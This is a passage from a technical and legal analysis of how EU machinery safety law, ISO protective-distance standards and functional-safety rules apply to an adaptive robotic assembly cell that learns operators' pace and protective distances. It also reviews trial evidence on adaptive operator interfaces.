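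The limit must also hold when the model is wrong. If the speed cap is part of the learning program, a fault in that program could remove it. Where exceeding the limit could injure someone, the cap belongs in a separate part of the control system that the learning program cannot alter. Such a cap keeps changes to a learned handover speed controlled. A learned protective distance likewise needs a fixed minimum, because without one its changes are uncontrolled, even if each is small and the cell records it.

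### Changes that nobody asked for

Section 1.2.3 allows a machine to be started only by voluntary use of a control provided for that purpose. The same rule applies to "a significant change in the operating conditions", and the Commission's guide gives adjusting the machine's speed as an example. Read on its own, this rule would prohibit a production cell that changes speed with the operator's heart rate.

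There are two exceptions. One lets the operator make the change with a device other than the usual control, if this creates no hazard, but the action must still be voluntary. A wristband that measures heart rate does not qualify, because a change in heart rate is not a voluntary action. The other exception lets a machine in automatic mode change its operating conditions without intervention, if no hazardous situation results. This probably covers the cell while it delivers parts in a continuous sequence. If the operator presses a button to call for each part, the cell is less clearly in automatic mode, and the builder would be safer having the operator confirm a new speed.

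According to the guide, automatic starting must be possible only when the necessary protection is in place and working correctly. It makes sense to apply the same condition to automatic acceleration, so that the cell may speed up only once the protection for the higher speed is active.

When judging whether a change is "significant", the builder should compare the cell's current speed with the speed it assessed, rather than with last week's. Otherwise, it could ignore small changes that add up. A cell that learns to move 1% faster each week makes no significant change in any week, but after a year it is about 68% faster.

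Section 1.3.6 adds that where a machine works under different conditions of use, people must be able to select and adjust those conditions safely and reliably. The guide gives different speeds as an example and explains that selecting a condition must, where necessary, also trigger the corresponding protective measures. When the cell selects a higher speed for an experienced operator, the protective distance must therefore increase too.

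### Moving parts and the protective distance

Section 1.3.7 requires the manufacturer to design moving parts to prevent contact that could lead to accidents, and to fit guards or protective devices where risks persist.

The assembly cell needs both approaches, because the operator has to take a part from the gripper. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), it and a companion specification, ISO/TS 15066, define four ways for robots to work with people:

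- the robot stops, and the control system monitors that it stays still;
- a person guides the robot by hand;
- the robot adjusts its speed and its separation from people;
- the robot's power and force stay low enough for contact to be acceptable.

At the handover, the builder can make the arm stand still or limit its force. While the arm swings between tray and bench at a higher speed, the builder can rely on keeping people away from it. The Directive requires protective devices to be at "an adequate distance from the danger zone", and people must not be able to reach parts while those parts are moving.

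The usual way to calculate that distance is

S = K × T + C

where S is the distance at which the sensor must detect a person, K the speed at which people approach, T the time from detection to standstill, and C an allowance for how far someone can reach past the edge of the detection field before the sensor responds. Take K as 1,600 millimetres per second, a walking pace, and C as 850 millimetres, about the length of an arm. If the cell stops in 0.40 seconds, S is 640 + 850 = 1,490 millimetres. If the cell has learned to move faster and now needs 0.65 seconds, S is 1,040 + 850 = 1,890 millimetres.

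A field set for the slower speed is then 400 millimetres too short. At 1,600 millimetres per second, a person covers that distance in a quarter of a second, so an operator could reach the arm a quarter of a second before it stops. This can happen when nothing in the cell has broken, and the model's assessment that this operator can cope with a faster rhythm may even be correct.

ISO 13855, the standard that contains this calculation, has a new edition. It dates from November 2024, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current formula as

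S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

The walking speed is still 1,600 millimetres per second. For hands and arms the value is 2,000, but a designer may use 1,600 if the higher figure gives a distance above 500 millimetres, as it does here. D<sub>DS</sub> replaces C, as the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation explains, and designers now have to consider reaching over, through and under the detection field. They use the largest allowance that applies, so the builder should not simply copy 850 millimetres from an old calculation. Z, which the example sets at zero, is a supplement for factors such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with age.

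The new edition also takes account of a hazard that keeps moving towards the person after detection. In the previous section's example, the cell took 0.1 seconds to react and the arm needed another 0.3 seconds to brake from 0.5 metres per second. With the same brakes, a stopping time of 0.65 seconds corresponds to about 0.92 metres per second:

| | Slower speed | Faster speed |
|---|---|---|
| Arm speed | 0.50 m/s | 0.92 m/s |
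| Stopping time | 0.40 s | 0.65 s |
| Distance from K × T + C | 1,490 mm | 1,890 mm |
| Arm's own travel before it stops | 125 mm | 344 mm |
| Distance including that travel | 1,615 mm | 2,234 mm |

If the arm moves straight towards the operator, the shortfall is therefore about 620 millimetres rather than 400. *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024), the description of the new edition by the British standards body BSI, links the calculation of dynamic distances to mobile applications. An arm bolted to the floor may not count as a mobile application, but its movement towards the operator shortens the gap in the same way.

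Pilz recommends using the highest of ten measurements of the stopping time. For an adaptive cell, the builder should take them at the highest speed and with the heaviest part that the envelope permits, because measurements at the delivery speed will not cover a higher speed that the cell learns later. The builder can then fix the field at 1,890 millimetres or let the safety controller switch between two fields. An operator standing 1,700 millimetres away is outside the smaller field but inside the larger one, so a controller that switches must enlarge the field first and prevent the arm from accelerating until the operator has moved back.

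### May a protective device adjust itself?

Under Section 1.4.3 of Annex I, protective devices "must be adjustable only by means of an intentional action." This requirement could conflict with any learned protective distance, because nobody acts intentionally at the moment the cell shortens the distance for an operator with steady movements.

The builder can reply that nobody has adjusted the device, because it was designed to have several distances and moving between them is part of normal operation. This argument is persuasive if the distances are fixed in advance and each is adequate for the conditions in which it applies. It is much less persuasive if the cell generates new distances as it learns, because no person chose them.

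The neighbouring provision on adjustable guards, which are physical barriers, supports the stricter view. It expressly allows them to adjust "manually or automatically", and the Commission's guide describes guards that adapt to the size of the workpiece. The section on protective devices contains no such permission. However, the sentence is presumably meant mainly to stop people or vibration from shifting a safeguard by accident, and the drafters probably did not have learning software in mind.

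ISO 13855 has a similar limit. According to the scope summary (ISO, 2024), the standard does not apply to safeguards that people can move by hand, without tools, closer to the hazard than the calculated distance. This exclusion refers to movement by hand, but software that can shorten the distance below the calculated value creates the same problem.

### How reliable the protection has to be

The right distance does not protect the operator if the control system fails to stop the arm. According to the Commission's guide, the performance a safety function needs depends on the risk it reduces, and the manufacturer must validate both hardware and software. The guide refers to the standards EN ISO 13849-1 and EN 62061 for this.

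ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions in five performance levels, from a, the lowest, to e. As *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains, a level depends on:

- the category, which describes the structure of the function, including whether a second channel takes over if the first fails;
- the average time until a channel fails dangerously;
- diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects;
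- how well the channels resist a common cause that would disable them together;
- the resulting probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

For level d, that probability must be below 0.000001 per hour, or one dangerous failure in a million hours.

Suppose a learned detector in the cell misses one approach in 10,000, and someone approaches ten times an hour. The detector will miss about 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.001 approaches an hour, or nearly two a year on a single shift. That rate is a thousand times the ceiling for level d. To get under the ceiling, the detector would have to miss fewer than one approach in ten million.

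The assumed detector is already good. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, put the typical error rate of learned models in common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. Models have improved since 2022, but the gap between these rates and one in ten million is very large.

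The comparison with level d is only indicative, however, because the numerical ceiling covers random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. As Adler and Klaes explain, functional safety standards treat every software fault as systematic, meaning that it is built into the design and will recur whenever the same conditions do. For such faults, the standards prescribe measures for developing and testing the software rather than a failure rate. A missed approach is much closer to a software fault than to a worn relay. The cell's hardware could therefore meet the figure for level d even if its detector performed very badly, and a builder who quotes only that figure leaves out the greater danger, which is that the detector will miss an approach.

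Average rates are also misleading when faults are systematic. If the detector tends to miss people in dark jackets against a dark floor, it may repeatedly miss one operator and never miss the others. Some missed approaches will be harmless because the arm is standing still or moving away from the person.

The builder also cannot easily prove a very low miss rate by testing. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than one approach in ten million, the builder would need about 30 million independent approaches without a miss. One cell with ten approaches an hour would take more than 340 years to collect them. Recorded and simulated approaches can speed this up, but only to the extent that they resemble those in the factory.

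### A learned model outside the safety functions

The builder can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the model out of the safety functions. The model proposes a handover speed. A conventional safety controller independently measures the arm's speed and the operator's distance, compares them with fixed limits and stops the arm if a limit is breached. These checks do not depend on how the model arrived at the speed, and the controller's program can be short, unchanging and thoroughly tested with established methods.

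Existing industrial collaborative robots typically rely only on predefined safety rules and do not process live data about the person, according to *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A builder can add learning without replacing those rules. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a neural network that learns from production data to predict how much the safety system will slow a robot down, and so estimate how long a work cycle will take. If the prediction is wrong, the production plan will be wrong, but the safety system will still slow the robot down.

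In *Sustainability Through Cognition Aware Safety Systems*, Mangler, Diwold and colleagues (2021) proposed a version that is closer to the assembly cell. Their system would estimate the operator's load, stress and attention, and would guide the person or adapt the machine before a safety stop became necessary. It would leave the certified safety system unchanged. That system would use laser scanners or similar devices, whose protected areas have invisible borders that a distracted worker can easily cross. Each unnecessary stop wastes time and energy and may spoil a part. The position paper explains how to measure the benefits but does not report any measurements.

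This design reduces output. Adler and Klaes point out that limiting the speed and force of a robot's gripper lowers its performance, and a fixed protective distance will sometimes stop the arm for an operator who would not have touched it. If stops become a nuisance, operators will look for ways to bypass the scanner. The Directive requires protective devices that are not easy to bypass, but a determined shift team can still bypass any device.

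The design can also fail in less obvious ways. The fixed limits may be wrong, for example if the builder sets the field for a stopping time of 0.40 seconds but allows speeds that need 0.65. The learning program and the controller may not actually be separate, because the program can write to the controller's settings or the controller accepts the program's report of the speed. And a model that learns to maximise output may run the arm up to the limits, so that it routinely brakes at emergency strength. This wears the brakes sooner and lengthens the stopping time, so the original distance becomes too short. The builder can reduce this risk by having the model aim well inside the limits and having the controller monitor the stopping time.

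### A frozen model inside a safety function

Some builders will want to use the model itself as a protective measure. A camera with a trained model can tell a person from a trolley, so the arm need not stop for the trolley. It might also detect that an operator is turning towards the arm before the operator gets any closer. Adler and Klaes regard this ability to respond to the situation as the main attraction, because simple protective measures often reduce performance more than safety requires.

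If the model is frozen, the builder can test the same version that it sells. Every unit can run the same version, and after an accident an investigator can replay the recorded inputs. The model could choose the protective distance from several that the builder has assessed, but it could still choose one that is too short to protect the operator.

The main weakness is that a frozen model may encounter conditions that its training data did not contain. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their temperature, which assumes that their body heat is visible through their clothing. If a factory issues thick insulated jackets in winter, that assumption may no longer hold, even though neither the machine nor the model has changed. The model may well still report with high confidence that the bench is empty.

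Adler and Klaes doubt that the existing standards can be extended to learned models simply by adding tables of approved measures. Those standards rely on decades of experience with ordinary programs and do not state how effective a software measure has to be, so there is no set value for a learned model's measures to match. Adler and Klaes propose assurance cases instead. An assurance case is a structured argument that starts from a claim, such as "the system always detects a worker in this area", and sets out the evidence and assumptions the claim depends on. The supplier of a detector can write one for its component, and the cell's builder must then show that each assumption holds in the cell.

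A safety argument suits learned models better than a table of measures, because the builder has to write down the assumption about jackets. But it moves much of the burden to whoever judges the argument. An auditor can check a list of tests fairly quickly, but will find it hard to spot one missing assumption in a plausible argument. For a detector that has to protect fingers, the builder would be wise to add a conventional scanner with a fixed minimum distance. The learned model can then increase that distance or slow the arm early, and the scanner still enforces the minimum if the model misses something.

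### In-service learning inside a safety function

In the remaining design, the cell keeps adjusting its protective distance as it learns how each operator moves. This avoids unnecessary stops and lets the cell lengthen the distance for someone who has become less steady. Continued learning might also fix the problem with winter jackets, if the cell receives reliable corrections when it has failed to detect someone.

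The cell will seldom receive corrections, because most missed approaches cause no injury and can go unnoticed. Dangerous movements are also rare, so the cell has few examples to learn from. Suppose an operator lunges at a falling part once every 500 working hours on average. There is about a 67% chance that the operator won't lunge in the first 200 hours, or five weeks. A model that treats five weeks without a lunge as evidence that an operator is steady will shorten the distance for about two in three such operators, even though each of them will eventually lunge.

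Updates also make the testing problem worse. Even if the builder had observed 30 million approaches without a miss, that result would apply only to the model tested. The builder would have no such evidence for the updated model.

Under the Directive, this design conflicts with the ban on uncontrolled changes in 1.2.1 and the rule on intentional adjustment in 1.4.3. A fixed minimum distance, as described in the previous section, would resolve the first conflict, but in effect it moves the model back outside the safety function. For learning to reduce the distance below that minimum, the builder must show that every future state of the model will be safe, and no method described here comes close to showing this.

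*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, suggests continuously checking how far an autonomous system has moved from its certified behaviour. For systems that keep learning, it would compare each change with an envelope of changes approved in advance, an idea taken from the US medical device regulator. Certain events, such as a collision or a breach of a force limit, would trigger a safe response whatever the other measurements showed. The proposal would also give the worst confirmed behaviour more weight than the average, which makes sense for a detector that repeatedly fails one operator.

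Such monitoring would help a factory notice drift, but it cannot replace the fixed minimum. Eide and Holt acknowledge that no single observable number shows how far a machine has drifted from its certified behaviour, so a monitor has to infer this from indirect signs. A protective distance may become too short before those signs are clear.

### What the technical standards offer for learned components

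*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment guarded by conventional safety functions, and AI used to design safety functions. The cell's builder faces a choice between the first two. The technical report summarises risk factors, methods and processes, but the certification company Nemko explains that it offers guidance, not mandatory requirements.

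Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, the first part will contain requirements for the same three uses. Engineers are to apply it together with the existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace performance levels. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that a third part, with worked examples, was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

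The four collaborative modes in the robot standards specify what the robot has to do, such as stop or keep its distance. They are not specific to learned components, so a builder who uses a model for one of these tasks must find evidence elsewhere that the model does it. The legal effect of following a standard belongs to the proof of conformity.

### The Machinery Regulation's new control clauses

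The EU Machinery Regulation keeps the four requirements above and adds several on learning and autonomy. Two of the additions to section 1.2.1 apply to every control system, and three apply only to self-evolving machines that can work with some autonomy.

| New requirement | Applies to | In the assembly cell |
|---|---|---|
| The risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be hazardous, even in a learning phase | All control systems | The builder sets the minimum distance for each speed, and the cell cannot learn its way below it |
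| The machine must be able to log interventions and uploaded versions of safety software for five years after each upload | All control systems | The log shows which version of the detector was installed when |
| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Self-evolving machines | The arm cannot learn a short cut through the space where the operator stands |
| The machine must be able to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep them for one year | Self-evolving machines | The record shows why the arm did or did not stop |
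| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety | Self-evolving machines | Someone can return the model to an earlier, safe state |

The clause on limits largely settles the argument about the word "uncontrolled". The Directive forbids uncontrolled changes that may be hazardous, while the Regulation forbids any hazardous change to settings or rules by the machine or its operators, even a controlled one. The Regulation still allows a cell to learn a slower speed or a longer distance in service, and a faster speed if the protection is adequate for it. But the words "could lead to hazardous situations" rule out a distance that is safe only if the model's assessment of the operator is correct.

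The clause expressly covers the learning phase, so a builder cannot excuse a cell's dangerous behaviour in the first few weeks by arguing that it is still adapting to the staff.

The clause on task and movement space is narrower than an operating envelope because it does not mention speed or force. An arm that stays within its permitted space can still move too fast, so the builder has to read this clause together with the clause on limits and the older rule on parameters, which the Regulation retains. "Task" is also vaguer than "space". Handing over the parts in a different order may be the same task or a new one, depending on how the builder has described the task, so it is worth describing it carefully in the instructions.

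The recording duties leave a gap for models that learn in service. The five-year log covers uploaded versions of safety software. A model that changes itself in the factory does so without an upload, so arguably only the one-year record of safety decisions applies. If a protective distance shrinks gradually over 18 months, the earliest data may be gone by the time of an accident. A sensible builder would save the model's state at regular intervals and keep it for longer, subject to the law on workers' data. Both records are only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an employer cannot rely on these clauses to get the data.

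The Regulation does not explain what "correcting" a machine means or who must be able to do it. An engineer can correct a conventional program by finding the wrong rule and changing it, but a neural network has no single rule to change. In practice, correcting one means stopping the learning, restoring an earlier version or overriding the model with a fixed setting. The builder has to prepare for all three, since an earlier version, for example, is useful only if somebody has saved it and knows that it was safe.

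Section 1.1.2 now also requires machines to be designed so that users can test the safety functions, where applicable. An employee can test a scanner with a fixed field by walking towards the arm and seeing whether it stops. The same test would show that a learned detector is working at all, but 20 successful tests are no evidence against a failure rate of one in 10,000. Section 1.3.7 now requires manufacturers to adapt the way they prevent contact risks to whether people and machines merely coexist in a shared space or interact. The assembly cell involves both, since the operator takes parts from the arm and also works beside it while it fetches the next one.

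Builders have little official guidance on the clauses about learning. According to IBF Solutions' news page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of the Commission's new guide on 5 November 2026. For section 1.2.1, those chapters explain only the points on external influences, including malicious attacks, and on the five-year log. In October the drafting group had still not fully agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions.

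The requirements may also grow. The 2026 amending regulation empowers the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (Northern Ireland Department for the Economy, 2026). EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety policy in Europe, gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline. A builder who designs a learning safety function for delivery in 2027 may therefore have to meet further requirements for units of the same model sold a year or two later.

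## Fitting the screen, controls and pace to the operator

A cell can stay within all its safe limits and still tire, confuse or hurry the person at the bench. Section 1.1.6 of Annex I to the European Union's Machinery Directive covers this problem. The manufacturer must reduce the discomfort, fatigue, and physical and psychological stress that operators face to the minimum possible under the intended conditions of use. In doing so, it must take account of ergonomic principles such as:

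- allowing for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina;
- leaving enough space for the body to move;
- avoiding a machine-determined work rate;
- avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration;
- fitting the interface to operators' foreseeable characteristics.

According to the European Commission's guide, this list is not exhaustive. The guide also explains that ergonomics belongs in a safety law because poor design can lead to musculoskeletal disorders and make accidents more likely.

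### Does the requirement favour adaptive machines?

The first and last principles seem to favour machines that adapt. If the assembly cell enlarges its text for an operator with poor eyesight and guides a novice step by step, it accommodates differences between operators that a single standard screen would not.

However, the Directive does not require the machine to make these adjustments itself. A manufacturer can fit an interface to the foreseeable operators before delivery, with large symbols, plain words and an adjustable font size. The rule on seats in section 1.1.8 suggests that the drafters had manual adjustment in mind. A seat must be "capable of being adapted to the operator", which in practice means that a person adjusts it and it then stays as it is. If a screen rearranges itself during the shift, an operator who cannot predict what it will show next has to keep watching it, which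 conflicts with the principle of avoiding lengthy concentration.

The words "minimum possible" could still make adaptation a duty. If adaptive screens clearly reduced strain and fixed ones did not, a manufacturer who supplied a fixed screen would be exposing operators to avoidable stress. The trials described below do not come close to showing that, so for now section 1.1.6 permits adaptive interfaces without requiring them.

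### Who sets the pace?

The classic example of a machine-determined work rate is a conveyor that brings the next part whether or not the worker is ready. The assembly cell is less rigid because it slows its handovers when wristband readings suggest that the operator is under strain. The Directive does not define a machine-determined rate, and the Commission's guide adds only that work rate covers pace and speed.

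The word "determined" refers to what decides the rate, and in this cell an algorithm decides it, however much data about the operator it uses. The builder can argue that the operator sets the pace, since the cell derives it from that person's own body. This argument is weaker, because operators do not choose their heart rate, and someone who wants to work more slowly for a reason the wristband cannot detect, such as a sore wrist, cannot make the cell slow down.

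The purpose of the requirement supports this reading. An algorithm that finds the fastest pace an operator can bear needs the same data as one that finds a comfortable pace. If using the operator's own data were enough to meet the requirement, both algorithms would comply, although the first would add to the stress that section 1.1.6 is meant to reduce.

An adaptive pace can still be lawful, because avoiding a machine-determined rate is one of several principles that the manufacturer must take into account. A pace that slows when the operator is under strain is probably better than a fixed one. The builder can improve on this at little cost by letting operators set their own maximum pace, with the algorithm working only below it, and by having the arm put parts on a small tray instead of handing over each one. If the arm delivers a part every 20 seconds and the tray holds four, the operator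 can pause for 80 seconds before the arm has to wait.

An adaptive pace can also rush the operator later in the shift if the production target stays the same. At one part every 20 seconds, the cell delivers 1,260 parts in seven hours. If it slows to one every 25 seconds for the first two hours, it delivers 288 parts, leaving 972 for the remaining five hours. The operator then has to make one every 18.5 seconds, which is faster than the normal pace. The builder does not set its customer's targets, but it can warn about this in the instructions. The Framework Directive requires the employer to adapt the work itself to the individual.

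### Controls that have to stay predictable

Other requirements favour machines that stay the same. Under section 1.2.2, operators must be able to identify the controls and use them safely, without hesitation or ambiguity. The guide recommends standardised colours, shapes and pictograms as far as possible, so that people are not surprised when they change tasks or machines. If a screen moves a button to where a model predicts the operator will want it, a novice may find it sooner, but an experienced operator may press the wrong button out of habit.

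Where one control can perform several actions, the machine must clearly display the action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. The guide applies this requirement to touch screens and suggests that the software show the action and wait for the operator to confirm it before signalling the machine's drives.

Suppose a button on the cell's screen means "next part" for an expert and "repeat the instruction" for a novice. The Directive allows this if the label shows the current meaning. But the label helps little if the cell changes profile while the operator is reaching for the button. The builder should therefore change a button's meaning only between tasks, and require confirmation if pressing it moves the arm.

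Section 1.2.2 also requires the indicators needed for safe operation. According to the guide, these include values such as speed, and their design must help operators detect abnormal behaviour quickly. Detection is harder in a cell whose normal speed varies, because a fault can look like an adaptation. The display should show the cell's target speed next to its actual speed.

### The operator profile as a mode selector

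Section 1.2.5 applies to machines with several operating modes that need different protective measures or work procedures. Such a machine must have a selector that can be locked in each position, and each position must correspond to a single mode. The manufacturer may replace the selector with another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. The guide's example is an access code for specially trained and authorised staff.

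An operator profile could be such a method. Suppose that only people with a month's training may use the cell's fastest handovers, which need a longer protective distance. The employer registers the trained staff, and the cell unlocks these handovers when one of them uses a personal badge. The profile then restricts access in the same way as an access code.

A profile that the cell infers is much harder to fit into section 1.2.5. The phrase "categories of operator" suggests groups that somebody can define and check in advance, such as people who have completed a course, and steady movements or a calm heart rate do not put an operator in such a group.

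*A user study for the evaluation of adaptive interaction systems* (Villani, Sabattini and colleagues, 2021) describes three profiles on INCLUSIVE's woodworking machine. Experts choose cutting tools quickly and without guidance, basic users go through the choice step by step, and users with special needs see one choice at a time, with larger pictures. In the trial, participants' own assessment of their computer skills and knowledge of the machine set their starting level. Self-assessment is acceptable for a screen that only gives more or less help, because the guide links the selector to procedures that differ in their effect on safety. It would be a poor basis for unlocking a faster robot, since people can overrate themselves.

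According to the guide, the means of selection are part of the safety-related control system if their failure can cause danger. The badge reader and its software therefore need the reliability of a safety function if a mistaken profile would let an untrained person start the fastest handovers. A learned model that infers the profile needs the same reliability, and the error rates in the previous section suggest that few models could provide it. The method must also withstand foreseeable misuse, such as lending a badge to a colleague.

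Defaulting to the most cautious profile, as in the risk assessment, makes most mistakes about the operator harmless. The cell could move someone to a more cautious mode automatically, and could require a badge and a confirmation to move them back. But an expert whom the cell treats as a novice may not find the function for clearing a jam, and may reach in by hand instead. Warnings, stop controls and fault recovery should therefore be the same in every profile. The Directive already requires the emergency stop to work in every mode.

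If modes have different protective measures, the automatic mode selection that Sabattini and colleagues wanted for INCLUSIVE is hard to reconcile with a selector that locks. Displaying a suggestion to use jog mode and leaving the selection to the operator would avoid the conflict.

### What INCLUSIVE's trials found

Villani and colleagues tested the woodworking interface with 18 employees of the machine's manufacturer, SCM, on the company's shop floor. Each participant did two tasks with both the usual and the adaptive interface, and half started with the adaptive one. The first task was to enter three cutting tools on the screen and mount them on the machine. The second was to deal with the error message "Spindle not locked".

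| Average result | Usual interface | Adaptive interface |
|---|---|---|
| Time to set up the tools | 223 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Errors while setting up | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Time to clear the fault | 1,098 seconds | 333 seconds |
| Errors while clearing the fault | 0 | 0.2 |
| Usability score (68 is average) | 57.4 | 78.3 |

The difference in set-up time is so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.623). The drop in set-up errors just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the reported statistic implies that this comparison covered only ten people. Participants cleared the fault much faster with the adaptive interface, but the usual one gave them no instructions at all, and the researchers recorded the maximum of 30 minutes for anyone who gave up. (It also explains the zero errors, since there was no procedure to get wrong.)

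The trial is weak evidence for adaptation because the new interface both guided people and adapted to them, while the old one did neither. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third interface that gave everybody the same videos and step-by-step help. The evaluation plan that Sabattini and colleagues published in 2018 had the same weakness, because its baseline was a system without support or adaptation. Some of the participants' suggestions were also unrelated to adaptation. For example, a fixed screen with bigger icons, which would suit thick fingers and gloves, would help every operator.

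*The INCLUSIVE system* (Villani, Sabattini and colleagues, 2021) adds trials of a panel-bending robot in Turkey, with 18 workers, and of software for managing driverless vehicles in Italy, with 17. Of the 53 participants at the three sites, 79.1% were satisfied or very satisfied with the adaptive system, and about 80% felt that it made them more productive. More than 30% found the amount of information rather excessive, which is disappointing for a system meant to simplify complicated screens. The two new sites had no earlier interface for the same tasks, so only the woodworkers could compare the adaptive system with an older one.

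The same paper reports an average time saving of 36.9%. This appears to be the simple average of the savings in the two woodworking tasks, 4.2% and 69.7%, and it obscures how little faster one of them became.

### Strain from the adaptation itself

According to Sabattini and colleagues, INCLUSIVE's design requirements were that an adaptive system must not itself cause strain, distract operators or manipulate them, and that operators have the right to refuse its help.

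At all three sites, physiological readings indicated sustained mental workload during the tests. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more satisfied participants tended to show more signs of strain. Villani and colleagues suggest that the readings may reflect alertness or interest in something new. *Smart and adaptive interfaces for INCLUSIVE work environment*, the project's report on the EU research portal CORDIS, mentions the strain of learning a new interface under experimental conditions.

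Both explanations are plausible, but the trials do not show which is right. The researchers did not report strain with the usual interface for comparison, and they recommend repeating the measurements after 6 or 12 months. They also correlated 18 questionnaire statements with 14 bodily measures. About 13 of these 252 correlations would look significant by chance alone. The paper marks about 30 as significant, so there may well be a real pattern, but no single correlation is strong evidence.

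If the readings do reflect interest, an assembly cell that used a strain model like INCLUSIVE's could slow down for an operator who is absorbed in the work as well as for one who is struggling. INCLUSIVE trained its model on 25 people doing mentally demanding tasks, so the model may recognise effort in general. Slowing down would disrupt the absorbed operator's comfortable rhythm for no reason, which is itself stressful.

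The participants' own judgement was more favourable. In the woodworking trial, 68% said the adaptive interface left them less stressed to a large or very large extent, and 26% said it did so only to a small or very small extent. These answers come from volunteers testing their employer's product, who had also had to deal with a fault without any help from the old interface.

Villani and colleagues list several known risks of adaptive interfaces. The system may misread what people need, interrupt them, change without explanation or give them no say. To address these risks, INCLUSIVE had the screen offer to step down one level when an operator's strain crossed a threshold, and the operator could decline. This keeps people in control, but the prompt interrupts someone who may already be struggling.

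### Evidence on pace

INCLUSIVE adapted screens and guidance, not the speed of a robot, so its results cannot show whether an adaptive pace reduces errors or stress. *User Experience of a Smart Factory Robot* (2016) reports interviews with five assembly workers who had 8 to 21 hours' experience with a robot. Two main findings were that the robot determined their work and speed, and that they wanted it to be more adaptive. Four of the five mistrusted its safety because it was so rigid.

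Five interviews cannot establish how common this complaint is or show that an algorithm would solve it. People who dislike a robot setting their speed may dislike it just as much when the speed varies. Villani and colleagues describe a different approach, taken from earlier research on an injection moulding cell where the operator has to work very fast to keep up with production. The cell's designers proposed moving tasks from the operator to the robot as fatigue builds up, so that the operator has less to do at the same pace.

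A useful experiment would have the same people work at a fixed pace, at a pace set by an algorithm and at one they set themselves, and compare their errors, output and strain. The self-set pace would be the most important comparison for section 1.1.6. If letting operators set the pace with a simple dial reduces stress as much as adjusting it from wristband data, the builder can avoid a machine-determined rate without monitoring the operators.

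### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The EU Machinery Regulation keeps sections 1.2.2 and 1.2.5 essentially unchanged but expands section 1.1.6. Manufacturers must now eliminate stress or reduce it to the minimum possible, and must consider at least the listed principles. A new principle covers demanding postures and forces beyond the operator's capacity. In the assembly cell, this affects the height and angle at which the arm holds out a part.

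The duty to fit the interface to operators' foreseeable characteristics now expressly covers machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, these machines must now also respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and communicate in a comprehensible way what they are going to do and why.

The clause on responding to people mentions words, gestures, facial expressions and body movement, but does not make clear whether the machine must use these or react to them. Few production machines can make facial expressions, so the first reading makes little sense for those. The second would encourage builders to install systems that read workers' faces, which raises separate legal problems. The words "where relevant" probably let the cell's builder choose something simpler, such as having the arm pause when the operator pushes the gripper away.

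It is fairly easy to show what the arm will do next, for example with a light or a short text, but harder to explain why. "Slower because your strain reading is high" is clear, but it also reveals something about the operator's health to everyone who can see the screen. "Automatic adjustment" protects the operator's privacy but explains very little. The builder could show the change on the main screen and give the reason only when the operator asks for it. This would also mean fewer messages, which matters because many INCLUSIVE participants already found the information excessive.

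The addition to section 1.3.7 on coexistence and interaction covers psychological stress as well as contact, and it applies to all machinery, whether or not it learns. This closes part of a possible gap for frozen models. If "self-evolving" does not cover them, the duty to explain planned actions does not apply, but section 1.3.7 still covers the stress that an arm can cause by changing speed without warning next to an operator.

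### A design check for the assembly cell

The check below turns these requirements into a working rule that operators should always be able to predict what the arm and the controls will do next. The cell can make a change silently if it affects neither the arm nor the controls. It should announce a change towards more caution, because an unexpected slowdown can also be hazardous. It should get the operator's consent before any change that makes the work more demanding, removes functions or unlocks new ones.

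Consent here means a deliberate action at the machine, such as pressing a button, not agreement to data collection. It cannot make up for missing protection, so an operator cannot consent to a protective distance that is too short.

| Change | How the cell may make it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larger text or an extra picture | Silently, if buttons and warnings stay in place | The interface fits the operator and the controls remain unambiguous |
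| Slower handovers or a longer protective distance | With an announcement before the next movement | The operator can adjust to the new rhythm |
| Return to the pace the operator chose earlier | With an announcement, once the protection for that speed is active | The operator has already accepted this pace |
| A simpler screen with fewer functions, because strain seems high | With consent | The reading may be wrong, and the operator may refuse help |
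| A new action for an existing button | With a new label between tasks, and with consent if the button moves the arm | Section 1.2.2 on controls with several actions |
| A pace above the operator's chosen maximum | With consent, and only within the operating envelope | The operator, not the algorithm, sets the work rate |
| A faster mode reserved for trained staff | With a badge and consent | Section 1.2.5 on categories of operator |
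| A hidden warning, or a distance below the fixed minimum | Not at all | Consent cannot replace protection |

If the cell learns in service and reaches the market on or after 20 January 2027, its announcements must also make available the reason for each change. The builder can test the scheme before delivery by pausing the cell at random moments and asking people which profile is active and what the arm will do next. If they often get it wrong, the cell is changing too much or announcing too little.

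## Proving conformity: standards, self-declaration and outside certification

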